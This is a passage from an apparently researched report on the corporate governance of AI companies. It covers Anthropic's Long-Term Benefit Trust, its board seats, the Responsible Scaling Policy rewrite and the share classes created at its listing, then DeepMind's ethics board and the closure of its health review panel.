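| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, joins the trust; Bahl and Robinson leave | 2 | 3 |
| February 2026 | Liddell joins the board | 3 | 3 |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joins the board | 4 | 3 |
| May 2026 | Kreps leaves the board | 3 | 3 |
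| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joins the trust | 3 | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves the trust | 3 | 3 |
| October 2026 | Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joins the trust | 3 | 4 |

The trust elected its first director, Kreps, about eight months later than the planned date of autumn 2023, and Anthropic has not explained the delay. When Anthropic announced the election, it also said that Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy was leaving the board, so the board stayed at four members. Stein-Perlman believed the departure was innocent but wished someone focused on safety had taken the seat.

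The trust had the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board from November 2024, but Anthropic did not announce that it had one until 14 April 2026, about 17 months later but still within the four years the company had promised. The majority ended after 38 days, when Kreps stepped down on 22 May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. The trust's fourth seat was still vacant on 7 October.

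It is also uncertain which directors Anthropic was counting. Anthropic did not credit the trust when it announced Liddell's appointment, and loops identified him as the trust's choice by elimination. One participant in the discussion of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* instead believed that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, had held a seat that passed to the trust in November 2024, and that the trust had left her in it. If he was right, the trust for a time let an executive keep a seat it could have given to an outsider. By September 2026, on loops's reading, common stockholders elected her.

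Delay can be reasonable, since a good candidate may need months to sell shares in a competitor or leave another job, and a hasty appointment could be worse than a vacancy. But the trust itself has also been short of members, apparently with fewer than five trustees ever since Matheny left in December 2023. Shah is the only one of the original five who remains.

Stein-Perlman regarded Matheny and Christiano as the trust's two AI safety experts. Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left for a US government post, two years before he joined OpenAI's safety committee. Their successors know more about security, law, economics and physics than about keeping AI systems under control. They may still care about the problem. One participant in the same discussion pointed out that Bernanke had endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.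 But trustees without much technical background have to rely more on what Anthropic's researchers tell them.

A trustee who hopes for an executive job has a reason to please executives, even without owning shares. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, seven months after Anthropic (2026) had announced him as a trustee with no financial stake in the company. Nothing suggests that he was lenient toward his future employer. If the trust agreement requires a gap between serving as a trustee and joining the company, it must be short.

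### Why one empty seat matters

The September 2026 charter provides for seven directors. The trust elects four, common stockholders elect two and holders of voting preferred stock elect one. The common stockholders' directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, and the preferred stockholders' director was Yasmin Razavi. When every seat is filled, the trust's directors can outvote the others by four to three.

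If one of the trust's seats is vacant, the vote can split three to three. The charter then gives the chief executive an extra vote to break the tie, if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. So if the trust's three remaining directors wanted to delay a model and the other three opposed them, Amodei could decide to go ahead with the launch, and the trust's directors would lose the final say to the executive they are meant to check.

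Amodei presumably could not use the extra vote on a motion to dismiss him, because he would have a conflict of interest. But a tied motion fails anyway, so he would keep his job unless the conflict also barred him from casting his ordinary vote. In that case, the trust's directors would win three to two.

The trustees can solve this problem by electing a fourth director, and the charter doesn't require anyone else to approve their choice. But the trust's directors might not always vote together. The charter also refers to a private voting agreement that the trust seems to have joined, and loops thinks the agreement could require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

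Earlier versions of the charter limited what the trust's directors could do alone, even with a majority of the board. Certain decisions, listed in a separate and unpublished investors' agreement, could need approval from either the preferred stockholders' director or 61 per cent of the board. A majority of three directors out of five (60 per cent) or four out of seven (57 per cent) fell short of that threshold. The September 2026 charter no longer contains this rule, though loops expects that the investors' agreement still gives the preferred stockholders' director some powers.

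### The rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy

The best test of the trust so far is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Versions before 3.0 committed Anthropic not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it could not build those safeguards.

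Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest security standards alone. It also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers might end up in the lead. The old policy had been looser than the binary trigger described in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a footnote already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones.

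The trust had a right to be consulted about the change but could not veto it. This had been the rule since 2023, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The board approved the rewrite unanimously, according to a *TIME* report relayed by Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Every director the trust had elected must therefore have supported it, including Liddell if he had taken his seat by then. Anthropic's announcement does not mention the trust, and the trustees have not said what they advised. The trust had only three trustees at the time, one of whom had joined a month earlier.

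The trustees may well have agreed with the company. Williams and Freund, who have no obvious stake, disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. The trustees may also have objected and lost. But if they had objected strongly, the trust could have elected directors who would vote against the change, since it had been entitled to a board majority for 15 months. It didn't, which suggests that the trustees either accepted the rewrite or did not consider it worth a confrontation.

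The new policy also gave the trust its first direct power over safety decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires regular Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models and explain why it is going ahead with them. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report and then share it with the trust. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already create much of the risk, the board and the trust must approve the report.

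The trust's veto covers the situation that worried critics most, in which Anthropic considers the overall danger high but continues because its rivals would. The trustees could in theory refuse to approve a report that relies on this argument, and directors could not outvote them. However, management drafts the report and would normally be the first to judge how much the argument about rivals matters. A report that reached the same conclusion by another argument would not need the trust's approval. Because the veto comes from company policy, the board can remove it after only consulting the trustees.

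Anthropic expanded the trust's role again on 29 April 2026. Version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy lets the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). For part-time trustees, this may be more useful than the veto because it gives them technical advice that doesn't come through management.

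### Whether the trust is powerless

Stein-Perlman made the main case against the trust in 2024. He argued that everything Anthropic had published was consistent with stockholders being able to remove the trustees' powers whenever they disliked a decision. Even if stockholders never did so, trustees who knew about the threat might avoid provoking them. He also inferred from Anthropic's silence that the details were embarrassing, since the company could easily have published a percentage. He argued that Anthropic should not take credit for a check that nobody could examine, but did not claim that the trust should be as powerful as possible.

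The charter resolved part of this. Stein-Perlman found no major problem in it and called the absence of bad news a small reason for optimism, and he later tentatively came to regard the thresholds as reasonable. Amazon and Google also turned out to have no votes, which ruled out the most worrying possibility, that these two large commercial partners could together abolish the trust. The rest of his original charge concerns the trust agreement. His inference from secrecy has lost some of its force, because Anthropic had not advertised the charter's thresholds either, and they turned out to be fairly demanding.

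A second objection is that legal power may not matter much. One participant in the discussion thought that Anthropic's employees and leaders had far more practical power than its board, and another warned against trusting formal structures after what happened at OpenAI. If most of Anthropic's staff threatened to follow a dismissed chief executive to another company, four votes on a board of seven would help about as little as four votes helped OpenAI's board in November 2023. The LTBT might do better if it had prepared its directors and explained its reasons to staff, but there is no sign yet that it has tried to build such support.

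The billions of dollars that Amazon and Google invested are little evidence that the trustees are weak. Others argued that the two companies would never have invested so much in a company that a handful of trustees could halt, but investors often accept a small chance of losing everything, and these two may have judged that the trustees were unlikely to order a long pause. The trust's appointments up to October 2026 gave them little reason to change their minds. It chose experienced executives for the board, and there is no public record of its directors voting against management.

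That record fits a trust that agrees with the company's leaders at least as well as it fits one that cannot resist them. Only a serious disagreement would show which it is, and none has become public. The trust agreement and the voting agreement would at least show who has the legal right to prevail in such a disagreement. In October 2026 loops urged Anthropic to publish both agreements immediately, and thought the coming share sale might force it to.

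## Anthropic's trust after the stock market listing of November 2026

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to check Anthropic's executives, kept its right to elect most of the directors. But the listing also gave 50.1 per cent of the general stockholder vote to Founder LLC, a company jointly controlled by seven co-founders who still help to run Anthropic.

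### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of the prospectus, describes the company's governance structure as "novel" and sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What the holder votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
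| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which has the only share | General matters, with 50.1 per cent of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The LTBT | Electing and removing the trust's directors | No |

General matters are those that all voting stockholders decide, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each.

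Amazon and Google both hold Anthropic's Class N shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts their stakes at 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of all outstanding stock, respectively, so two partners with no general vote own more than a quarter of the company. Zinner shares the byline with a bot, so the article calls for some caution, but it links its main figures to the final prospectus.

Anthropic's Class N shares generally become Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer gets votes the seller never had. If Amazon sold its whole stake on the market, every other Class A holder would lose some voting power, but Founder LLC would lose none.

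### Why new shares never dilute the founders

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. For each general vote, it carries however many votes it takes to reach 50.1 per cent of the total, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains. If A is the number of Class A votes and F is the number of Class F votes, then:

F ÷ (F + A) = 0.501, so F = A × 0.501 ÷ 0.499, or about 1.004 × A

If there are 8 billion Class A shares, the Class F share carries about 8.03 billion votes. If Anthropic then issues another 2 billion Class A shares, the Class F share's votes rise to about 10.04 billion. An investor who owned 800 million shares throughout would drop from 4.99 to 3.99 per cent of the general vote, while Founder LLC would stay at 50.1 per cent.

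Anthropic's Class F stock is stronger than ordinary supervoting stock. A founder whose shares carry ten votes each loses voting power by selling them, and usually also when the company issues new shares. Anthropic's co-founders could sell most of their Class A shares and keep their Class F votes, which do not depend on their economic stake, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report on the prospectus.

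Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares the arrangement with that of the New York Times. The newspaper's controlling family elects most of its directors through a special class of stock, a power similar to the trust's at Anthropic. But the family also profits from owning part of the business, whereas the trust's share pays nothing.

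Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each co-founder's personal holding of ordinary stock carries about 1.6 per cent of the total vote after the sale. The seven holdings together carry about 11 per cent, which brings the founders' share of the general vote to about 61 per cent when they all agree.

### How seven people cast one share's votes

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how it uses the Class F share, although some decisions need more. Four people can therefore control most general votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Dario Amodei can't do so alone, and four of the other founders could presumably vote him off the board if he holds one of the seats that the general vote fills.

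If the founders do not reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, subject to a quorum. For example, if three founders support a merger, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders vote 70 to 30 in favour, the Class F votes also split 70 to 30 and the merger wins the general vote. When Founder LLC is divided, the Class A holders therefore decide the outcome, though the founders own more than a fifth of that class.

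*Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, contrasts this with SpaceX, where power is concentrated in Elon Musk. Seven people can restrain one another, while a single controlling founder has no such check. But the seven are not independent voters, because two are siblings, the other five work at the company Dario Amodei runs, and the group has stayed together since leaving OpenAI in 2020. Founder LLC therefore protects Anthropic from one founder's impulses much better than it protects the trust from management.

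### The seventh seat on the board

According to Zinner, the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and the general vote elects the other three, but the trust needs an additional approval to fill one of its seats. It can therefore count on only three, the same number as the founders.

Before the listing, common stockholders elected two directors and preferred stockholders elected one. Founder LLC now has a majority of the vote for those three seats, so outside investors can no longer fill any of them against the founders' wishes.

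The charter must name whoever gives the additional approval. Neither Libnanews nor The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the October filing, mentions the requirement, and the holder remains unconfirmed. The answer matters a great deal:

- If Founder LLC gives the approval, executives can hold the trust to three seats by rejecting every candidate.
- If the full board gives it, the trust's three directors need at least one vote from the founders' side.
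- If employees give it through their Class E shares, the trust has to persuade people who depend on management for their jobs but may not agree with it.
- If only the independent directors give it, the requirement is probably a mild one, since the trust elects most of them.

The wording on the cover of Anthropic's S-1 is compatible with any of these. It says that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect its directors, who will be a majority of the "authorized" members of the board. Because an empty seat still counts as authorised, the trust can hold a majority of authorised seats while its directors are only half of those voting.

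Suppose the trust chooses an expert on controlling AI systems for the seventh seat, but whoever has the right to approve the choice rejects her and the next two candidates, so the seat stays empty. The trust's three directors then want two more months of tests on a new model, while the founders' three directors want to release it. Under the September 2026 charter, the chief executive had an extra vote to break such a tie, so Amodei could have decided to release the model.

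Neither The Standard nor Libnanews mentions the chief executive's casting vote, and whether it survived the listing is unconfirmed. If it did, management's side wins every tie while the seat is empty. An approval right held by the founders would then come close to a veto over the trust's majority, because they could gain control of a divided board by refusing approval.

Without a casting vote, a tied motion fails, so the effect of a tie depends on who needs the motion to pass. If management can release a model unless the board objects, a tied vote on delaying the release would let it go ahead. If company policy requires the board's approval, a tie would stop the release. Anthropic's policy already requires the board's approval for a Risk Report that relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models. The trust's directors could protect themselves against a future deadlock by adding more approval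 requirements while they have the votes.

A more sympathetic explanation is that the seventh seat may also be meant for a tiebreaker acceptable to both the trust and whoever holds the approval right. In many arbitrations, each side picks one arbitrator and both must accept a third, who decides if the first two disagree. A similar arrangement at Anthropic might produce sensible compromises, but it would give the trust less power than the board majority that Anthropic said in 2023 the trust would elect.

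It would also make the seventh director harder to hold to account. If the trust removed her, it would need the approval again to replace her, and might face a divided board in the meantime. The trust left its fourth seat empty for more than four months in 2026, even without any known dispute over candidates.

The trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. If it ever wanted a new one, the seventh director's vote could be decisive, because the trust's other three directors are one short of a majority when all seven vote.

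### How founders and employees could overrule the trust

While Anthropic was private, stockholders could change the trust's rights in the charter with the board's support and either 85 per cent of all votes or set percentages of three groups of stock. Two of those groups were preferred stock, which usually converts to common stock when a company lists. Anthropic therefore presumably replaced the three-group formula with a new one.

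*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the best clue to the new rule. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, read the October filing and concluded that the founders would largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust.

The claim fits what Anthropic says about Class E. These shares go only to employees who are not co-founders, pay nothing and carry votes on a few matters. A vote on the trust's future is one of the few plausible reasons to create such a class. But Mowshowitz gives no percentages in his summary, and Anthropic amended the filing three times after he wrote it, according to Bercea's timeline in *Anthropic IPO*. The route probably exists, but how hard it is to use is unconfirmed.

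The difficulty depends on how many founders and what share of employees must agree. If four founders and a simple majority of employee votes were enough, one unpopular decision by the trust's directors could put the trust at risk. Meeting a requirement of six founders and 80 per cent of employees would take something like the revolt at OpenAI in November 2023. That threshold is high but reachable, since 91 per cent of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding that the board resign. If they had held Class E shares under such a rule, they and the founders could have overruled the board lawfully, without threatening to leave.

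A good argument for giving employees this power is that a vote does less damage than a mass resignation. Employees could also refuse to join the founders, which would leave the trust's powers intact, and those who came to Anthropic for its mission might well do so.

The main argument against giving employees a vote is that executives can shape the electorate. They decide whom to hire, promote and dismiss, which gives them more influence over employees than over public stockholders. Many employees also own shares or options, so they could lose money if the trust's directors held back a model.

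### Other ways for the trust to lose power

The agreement that governs the trust is a separate weak point. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. The article covered a paper on OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, evidently Fried and Reiter's, which rated Anthropic's arrangement as the better model.

The Class F share changes who could use such a power. If Class F votes count towards the supermajority, investors cannot reach it without Founder LLC. For illustration, if the old 85 per cent threshold still applied, the founders would start with about 61 per cent and need another 24 percentage points, or about three-fifths of the votes that other Class A holders have. The power, which Anthropic designed as a failsafe against a badly performing trust, would then belong mostly to the company's executives.

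A drafter could avoid this by excluding Class F votes from the count, as the old charter excluded the trust's own votes. Public investors would then matter more, and the founders would need many more allies.

Stockholders might also try to change the Class T share. Libnanews reports that the share has separate conditions for amendment but does not give the thresholds. As loops found, the September charter did not allow conversion without the trust's consent. Delaware's rule on class votes should still let the trust block an ordinary amendment that weakens its share.

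That protection probably doesn't apply if the charter already lets certain groups vote to convert the Class T share or remove its powers. Using such a rule is probably not an amendment, so the trust would have no separate vote unless the rule gave it one. A founder-and-employee override may work this way. This is a legal inference, and no court has considered it for Anthropic.

Somebody else could also obtain the share. The Standard reports that Anthropic planned for a holder of Class T stock who is not bound by the company's mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". Anthropic says its plans for such events are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

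The safeguard is fairly weak because directors of a public benefit corporation can easily satisfy their duty to balance profit with other interests. If the share passed to a holder without the trust's purpose, that holder could elect directors who gave safety very little weight and still met their legal duty. The conditions for transferring the share therefore matter as much as the conditions for amending its terms.

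### What happens when the founders leave

According to Libnanews, a transition begins if there are fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The founders' majority can therefore last about a year and a half after the number of eligible founders falls below three. It can also end if Founder LLC is dissolved.

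Before then, if only three founders were left, two of them would be a majority inside Founder LLC and could direct 50.1 per cent of the general vote. Public stockholders would be no closer to control than they were with seven founders.

Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The trust keeps its seats if it still has the Class T share. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have left, but he calls it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' lack of AI expertise supports that description, and this lack may matter more once the technically skilled founders have left.

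The Standard reports that the board will also divide at that point into three groups of similar size, which serve staggered three-year terms. Many companies once used such terms to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer who wins every seat up for election in one year still has to wait for the others. At Anthropic, such a buyer could not win a majority anyway as long as the trust elected four directors. The staggered terms would matter more if the trust had lost its share or a seat was empty.

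Staggered board terms could also make it harder for the trust to replace directors. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove a director from a staggered board only for cause. Unless Anthropic's charter exempts the trust's directors from this rule, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace one who disappointed them. An exemption seems likely, because Anthropic tells investors that the trust can generally remove the directors it elects.

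### Anthropic's safety and nominating committees

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the October filing were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The trust fills both their seats, so neither depends on the founders for re-election. Narasimhan's job at Novartis gives him experience of an industry where regulators can refuse a product on safety grounds, and Liddell has worked in the Trump White House. Both are part-time, and neither specializes in AI systems.

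OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but The Standard does not mention this power for Anthropic's committee. Anthropic's committee, like Pellworth's, may depend on the directors who would outvote it. If the trust has four directors in office, they can protect the committee, but if it has only three, the founders' side may be able to stop them from giving the committee new powers.

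Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, sits on the board's nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to oversee board nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for electing directors. Anthropic has used this exemption, for which it qualifies because the trust can elect a majority of the board. The trust's power over the board therefore has the odd effect of letting an executive onto a committee that would otherwise have to be independent.

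Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, but Zinner reports that they must first notify this committee. The committee cannot veto their choice, and the new rule may be no worse than the one in place while Anthropic was private, when trustees had to consult the directors and chief executive. But the president still learns in advance who might join the body that elects most of the board, and she has time to object or suggest someone else.

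One of the five trustee positions was still vacant when the final prospectus came out, so three trustees could agree on a successor. Trustees can serve any number of terms. The other trustees, rather than the nominating committee, decide whether to renew a term, and this limits Daniela Amodei's influence.

The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they elect can have one. Reed Hastings had stock awards of 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offer price, according to Financial Express. A charitable fund he set up had expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. The awards are a small sum for a billionaire, and gains inside the fund can go only to charity. Liddell's proposed $3 million purchase is a little more awkward because he sits on the safety and risk committee.

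### Anthropic's reasons and investors' objections

Anthropic told investors that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times reports that the company wanted to put the public good ahead of market forces. According to CNBC, as cited by UA.News, the arrangement also makes it harder to carry out an unwanted merger or takeover or to remove directors. Anthropic has long worried about powerful AI falling into the wrong hands, and a listed company cannot control who buys its shares on the market.

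The trust already made a hostile takeover of the board difficult. The Class F share adds protection for the other three seats and for any merger or charter amendment that goes to a general vote. It may also protect the trust, since investors who dislike the trust's decisions probably need the founders' help to act. The listing has left the trust less exposed to pressure from investors but more dependent on the executives it oversees.

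Anthropic could argue that the founders share the trust's aims, and their pledge to give 80 per cent of their equity to charity offers some support for this. After the sale, each founder held roughly 240 million shares, including options and stock awards, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Giving away 80 per cent would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge reduces what they would personally gain from a risky launch, but it doesn't affect their votes or remove their other reasons to keep going, such as the belief that Anthropic must stay ahead of less careful rivals.

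Investor-side critics object mainly to the concentration of power. Protos called even seven people a worryingly small number to control the company and stressed that four would be enough to do so. Anthropic warns share buyers that they cannot change the outcome of a general vote "regardless of how they vote". The Standard notes that large US companies have mostly moved away from staggered boards this century because annual elections make directors more responsive to stockholders on pay and strategy.

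Reuters raises an objection more relevant to safety, which is that stockholders sometimes notice a danger that a company's founder would rather ignore. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after resisting activists who had tried for years to raise the issue at its annual meetings. If Anthropic's stockholders ever thought the company was taking too many risks with its models, they could lose a vote even if every stockholder except Founder LLC agreed with them.

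Mowshowitz worries that Anthropic is trying too hard to look like a normal company. He thinks the filing downplays both the danger of advanced AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and makes clear that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. But according to NDTV Profit, Anthropic also warned investors that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. If the trust's directors did hold back a model, stockholders would find it harder to claim they hadn't been warned.

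Investors were willing to buy on these terms. Anthropic raised the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million and priced them above its planned range of $70 to $78. This is only weak evidence that investors approved of the governance, because they may have expected the trust to interfere rarely, or valued the business so highly that they did not care how it was governed. The shares might also have sold for even more with better voting rights.

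The listing made it easier for small stockholders to sue. Before it, they would have needed 2 per cent of Anthropic's shares, about 264 million, to sue the directors over their balancing duty under public benefit corporation law. Now that the company is listed, they need only $2 million worth, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price. Investors angry about a delayed model could easily afford that many, and so could a group that thought a release was reckless.

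## Oversight bodies inside Google and Meta

No nonprofit or trust elects the directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, or of Meta. The founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, spent years asking Google for a structure closer to OpenAI's or Anthropic's and did not get it. Meta gave a group of outsiders secure seats and substantial funding, but only to judge what people post on its platforms.

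### The ethics board Google promised in 2014

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million and agreed as part of the deal to set up an ethics and safety board, according to The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017). Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, said that as far as he knew Google had not made the highest offer, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised to set up the board.

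The public learned of the board only through a leak. In January 2016 Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened it, called it "an internal board", and said its main purpose so far had been to educate its own members. DeepMind refused to name them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the board's low profile, arguing that a body concerned with the long term should be set up well rather than quickly. That is a fair reason to start slowly, but it doesn't explain why DeepMind had to keep the names secret.

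A contract may have backed the ethics board. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*, reported that DeepMind and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale closed. The agreement gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. One anonymous source said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing against Google, and another said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement.

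If these sources were right, the board was meant to be independent of Google but not of the people who ran DeepMind. It might have stopped Google from taking over a dangerous technology, but three of its members would have been judging their own work. The agreement also seems to have covered only AGI, so someone would first have had to decide that a system qualified as AGI. The founders kept asking for a separate legal structure after they had this contract, which suggests they didn't think it was enough.

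### Reviewers who could publish what they liked

DeepMind was much more open about its health business. DeepMind Health, launched in February 2016, made an app called Streams that alerted hospital staff to patients with signs of acute kidney injury. It handled the records of 1.6 million patients of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), and many people worried that Google would get hold of them. DeepMind therefore recruited nine outsiders as independent reviewers, including the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, chaired the group.

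The reviewers of DeepMind Health had unusual freedom. Huppert recalls in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that they could see anything inside the company except confidential patient data, signed no confidentiality agreements, and had a budget to commission their own investigations. Their one real obligation was to publish an annual report, over which the company had no say. They hired a security firm to examine everything from the app's code to the physical security of the data centre, then published its findings in full, including a few minor failings. They also commissioned a legal opinion on DeepMind's data-sharing agreement with a London hospital, and Huppert believes the company did not know whom they had hired until afterwards.

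The reviewers had good access, but their independence was weaker. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) set out new terms in its second annual report. Reviewers had been unpaid as a sign of independence, but would now receive £6,157 a year. Appointments would last one year, with a suggested maximum of three years that could be extended. The chair and a representative of DeepMind Health would nominate new reviewers, and DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. Suleyman led the applied side of the company, so the executive responsible for the health business apparently chose its reviewers. The reviewers also agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report.

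DeepMind's reviewers also had no power to stop anything. According to Hodson, one reviewer, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than oversight. He had asked Suleyman to give the reviewers the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman reportedly scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Huppert replied that reviewers who could speak openly were a more radical form of governance than Bracken had expected. Publicity did get results, since the panel found that DeepMind's work with patients had changed radically after the panel's first report. But publicity works best when a company wants to avoid embarrassment and intends to keep the panel.

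### How the panel ended

In June 2018 the reviewers asked what would happen if Alphabet told DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do, or if a new chief executive took over. The law would still apply, but DeepMind Health had promised more than the law required. They asked, "Could this all be ended?" and urged DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from Alphabet.

It ended within five months. On 13 November 2018, five days after the creation of Google Health became public, DeepMind announced that its health business would join the new unit. Its partner hospitals had three days' notice. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent*, a reprint from the *Financial Times*, reports that the review panel would be shut down. A spokesperson said the panel was designed for a British entity and was unlikely to suit a global effort. That may justify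 redesigning the panel, but Huppert notes that neither group that inherited the work has used an equivalent approach.

The hospitals had more protection than the reviewers because they had contracts. DeepMind told Hodson that none of those contracts had yet moved to Google and that they would move only with the hospitals' consent. The reviewers had signed a pledge and had no other contract, so nobody needed their consent to abolish the panel. A contract probably couldn't have preserved the panel permanently, but it could have required a year's notice before the panel closed or a similar panel at Google Health. Without such rights, a parent company that reorganises can abolish its oversight body.

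Suleyman and King (2017) wrote in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that the panel had "full access to our work". The lack of confidentiality agreements left the reviewers free to talk, but it also meant that nobody could tell them about confidential matters at Alphabet, as Huppert later acknowledged. Those matters presumably included plans to absorb DeepMind Health. Techzine, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the panel and DeepMind had disagreed about access to information, whether recommendations should bind the company, and how independent the company was of Google.

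Google's next attempt to involve outsiders was even shorter. In 2019, it cancelled an ethics council after about a week; the council would have had eight members and met four times that year (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). Four meetings would have left little time to examine a company of Google's size.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave

Meanwhile, DeepMind's founders were negotiating for a legal structure of their own. They considered at least three forms:

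- **A nonprofit-style company.** DeepMind would have had the same kind of legal structure as a nonprofit, because its founders thought a single corporation should not control such powerful AI.
- **A "global interest company".** Parmy Olson, the journalist who reported the end of the talks in *The Wall Street Journal*, describes this plan in her 2024 book *Supremacy*. It would have combined a business with a public mission and put outsiders on the board.
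- **A spin-out with new money.** Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again. Lawyers and bankers pressed Google to agree for three years, according to the writer Sebastian Mallaby, whose book is the subject of Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026).

Google ended the talks in April 2021. *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging* quotes the reported reason, which was that a nonprofit-style structure made no sense given how much money Google had put into DeepMind. According to Olson's newspaper report, an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work instead.

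DeepMind's accounts help explain Google's position. In 2017, DeepMind lost £282 million (roughly $360 million), even after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. At that rate, Hoffman's $1 billion would have covered less than three years of losses, even if none of it had gone to Google, which owned DeepMind outright. An independent DeepMind would soon have needed other investors, and OpenAI's restructuring shows what investors can ask for.

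DeepMind's founders had some leverage over Google. Hodson argued in 2019 that Hassabis held considerable power over the company as long as DeepMind's researchers were loyal to him, since Google would rather own their employer than see them move to Facebook or Apple. OpenAI's staff used the same kind of leverage in November 2023, but they had Microsoft's job offer to fall back on. DeepMind's founders had a $1 billion pledge but no known offer like Microsoft's, so a threat of mass departure would have been much less convincing.

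Separating DeepMind from Google would not by itself have made a board independent of Hassabis. Mallaby describes a common criticism that Hassabis is so consumed with winning the race to build AI that it distorts DeepMind's mission, though he considers this normal for a successful founder. A separate board's ability to check Hassabis would have depended on who chose its members. The published accounts give much more detail about how DeepMind would have separated from Google than about how it would have been overseen.

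### Google's oversight of its models now

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined Google DeepMind. The unit's main safety policy is its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines the capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm. Under the February 2025 version, when a model nears one of those levels, an internal governance body must review and approve the response plan. The policy lists three such bodies as examples: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

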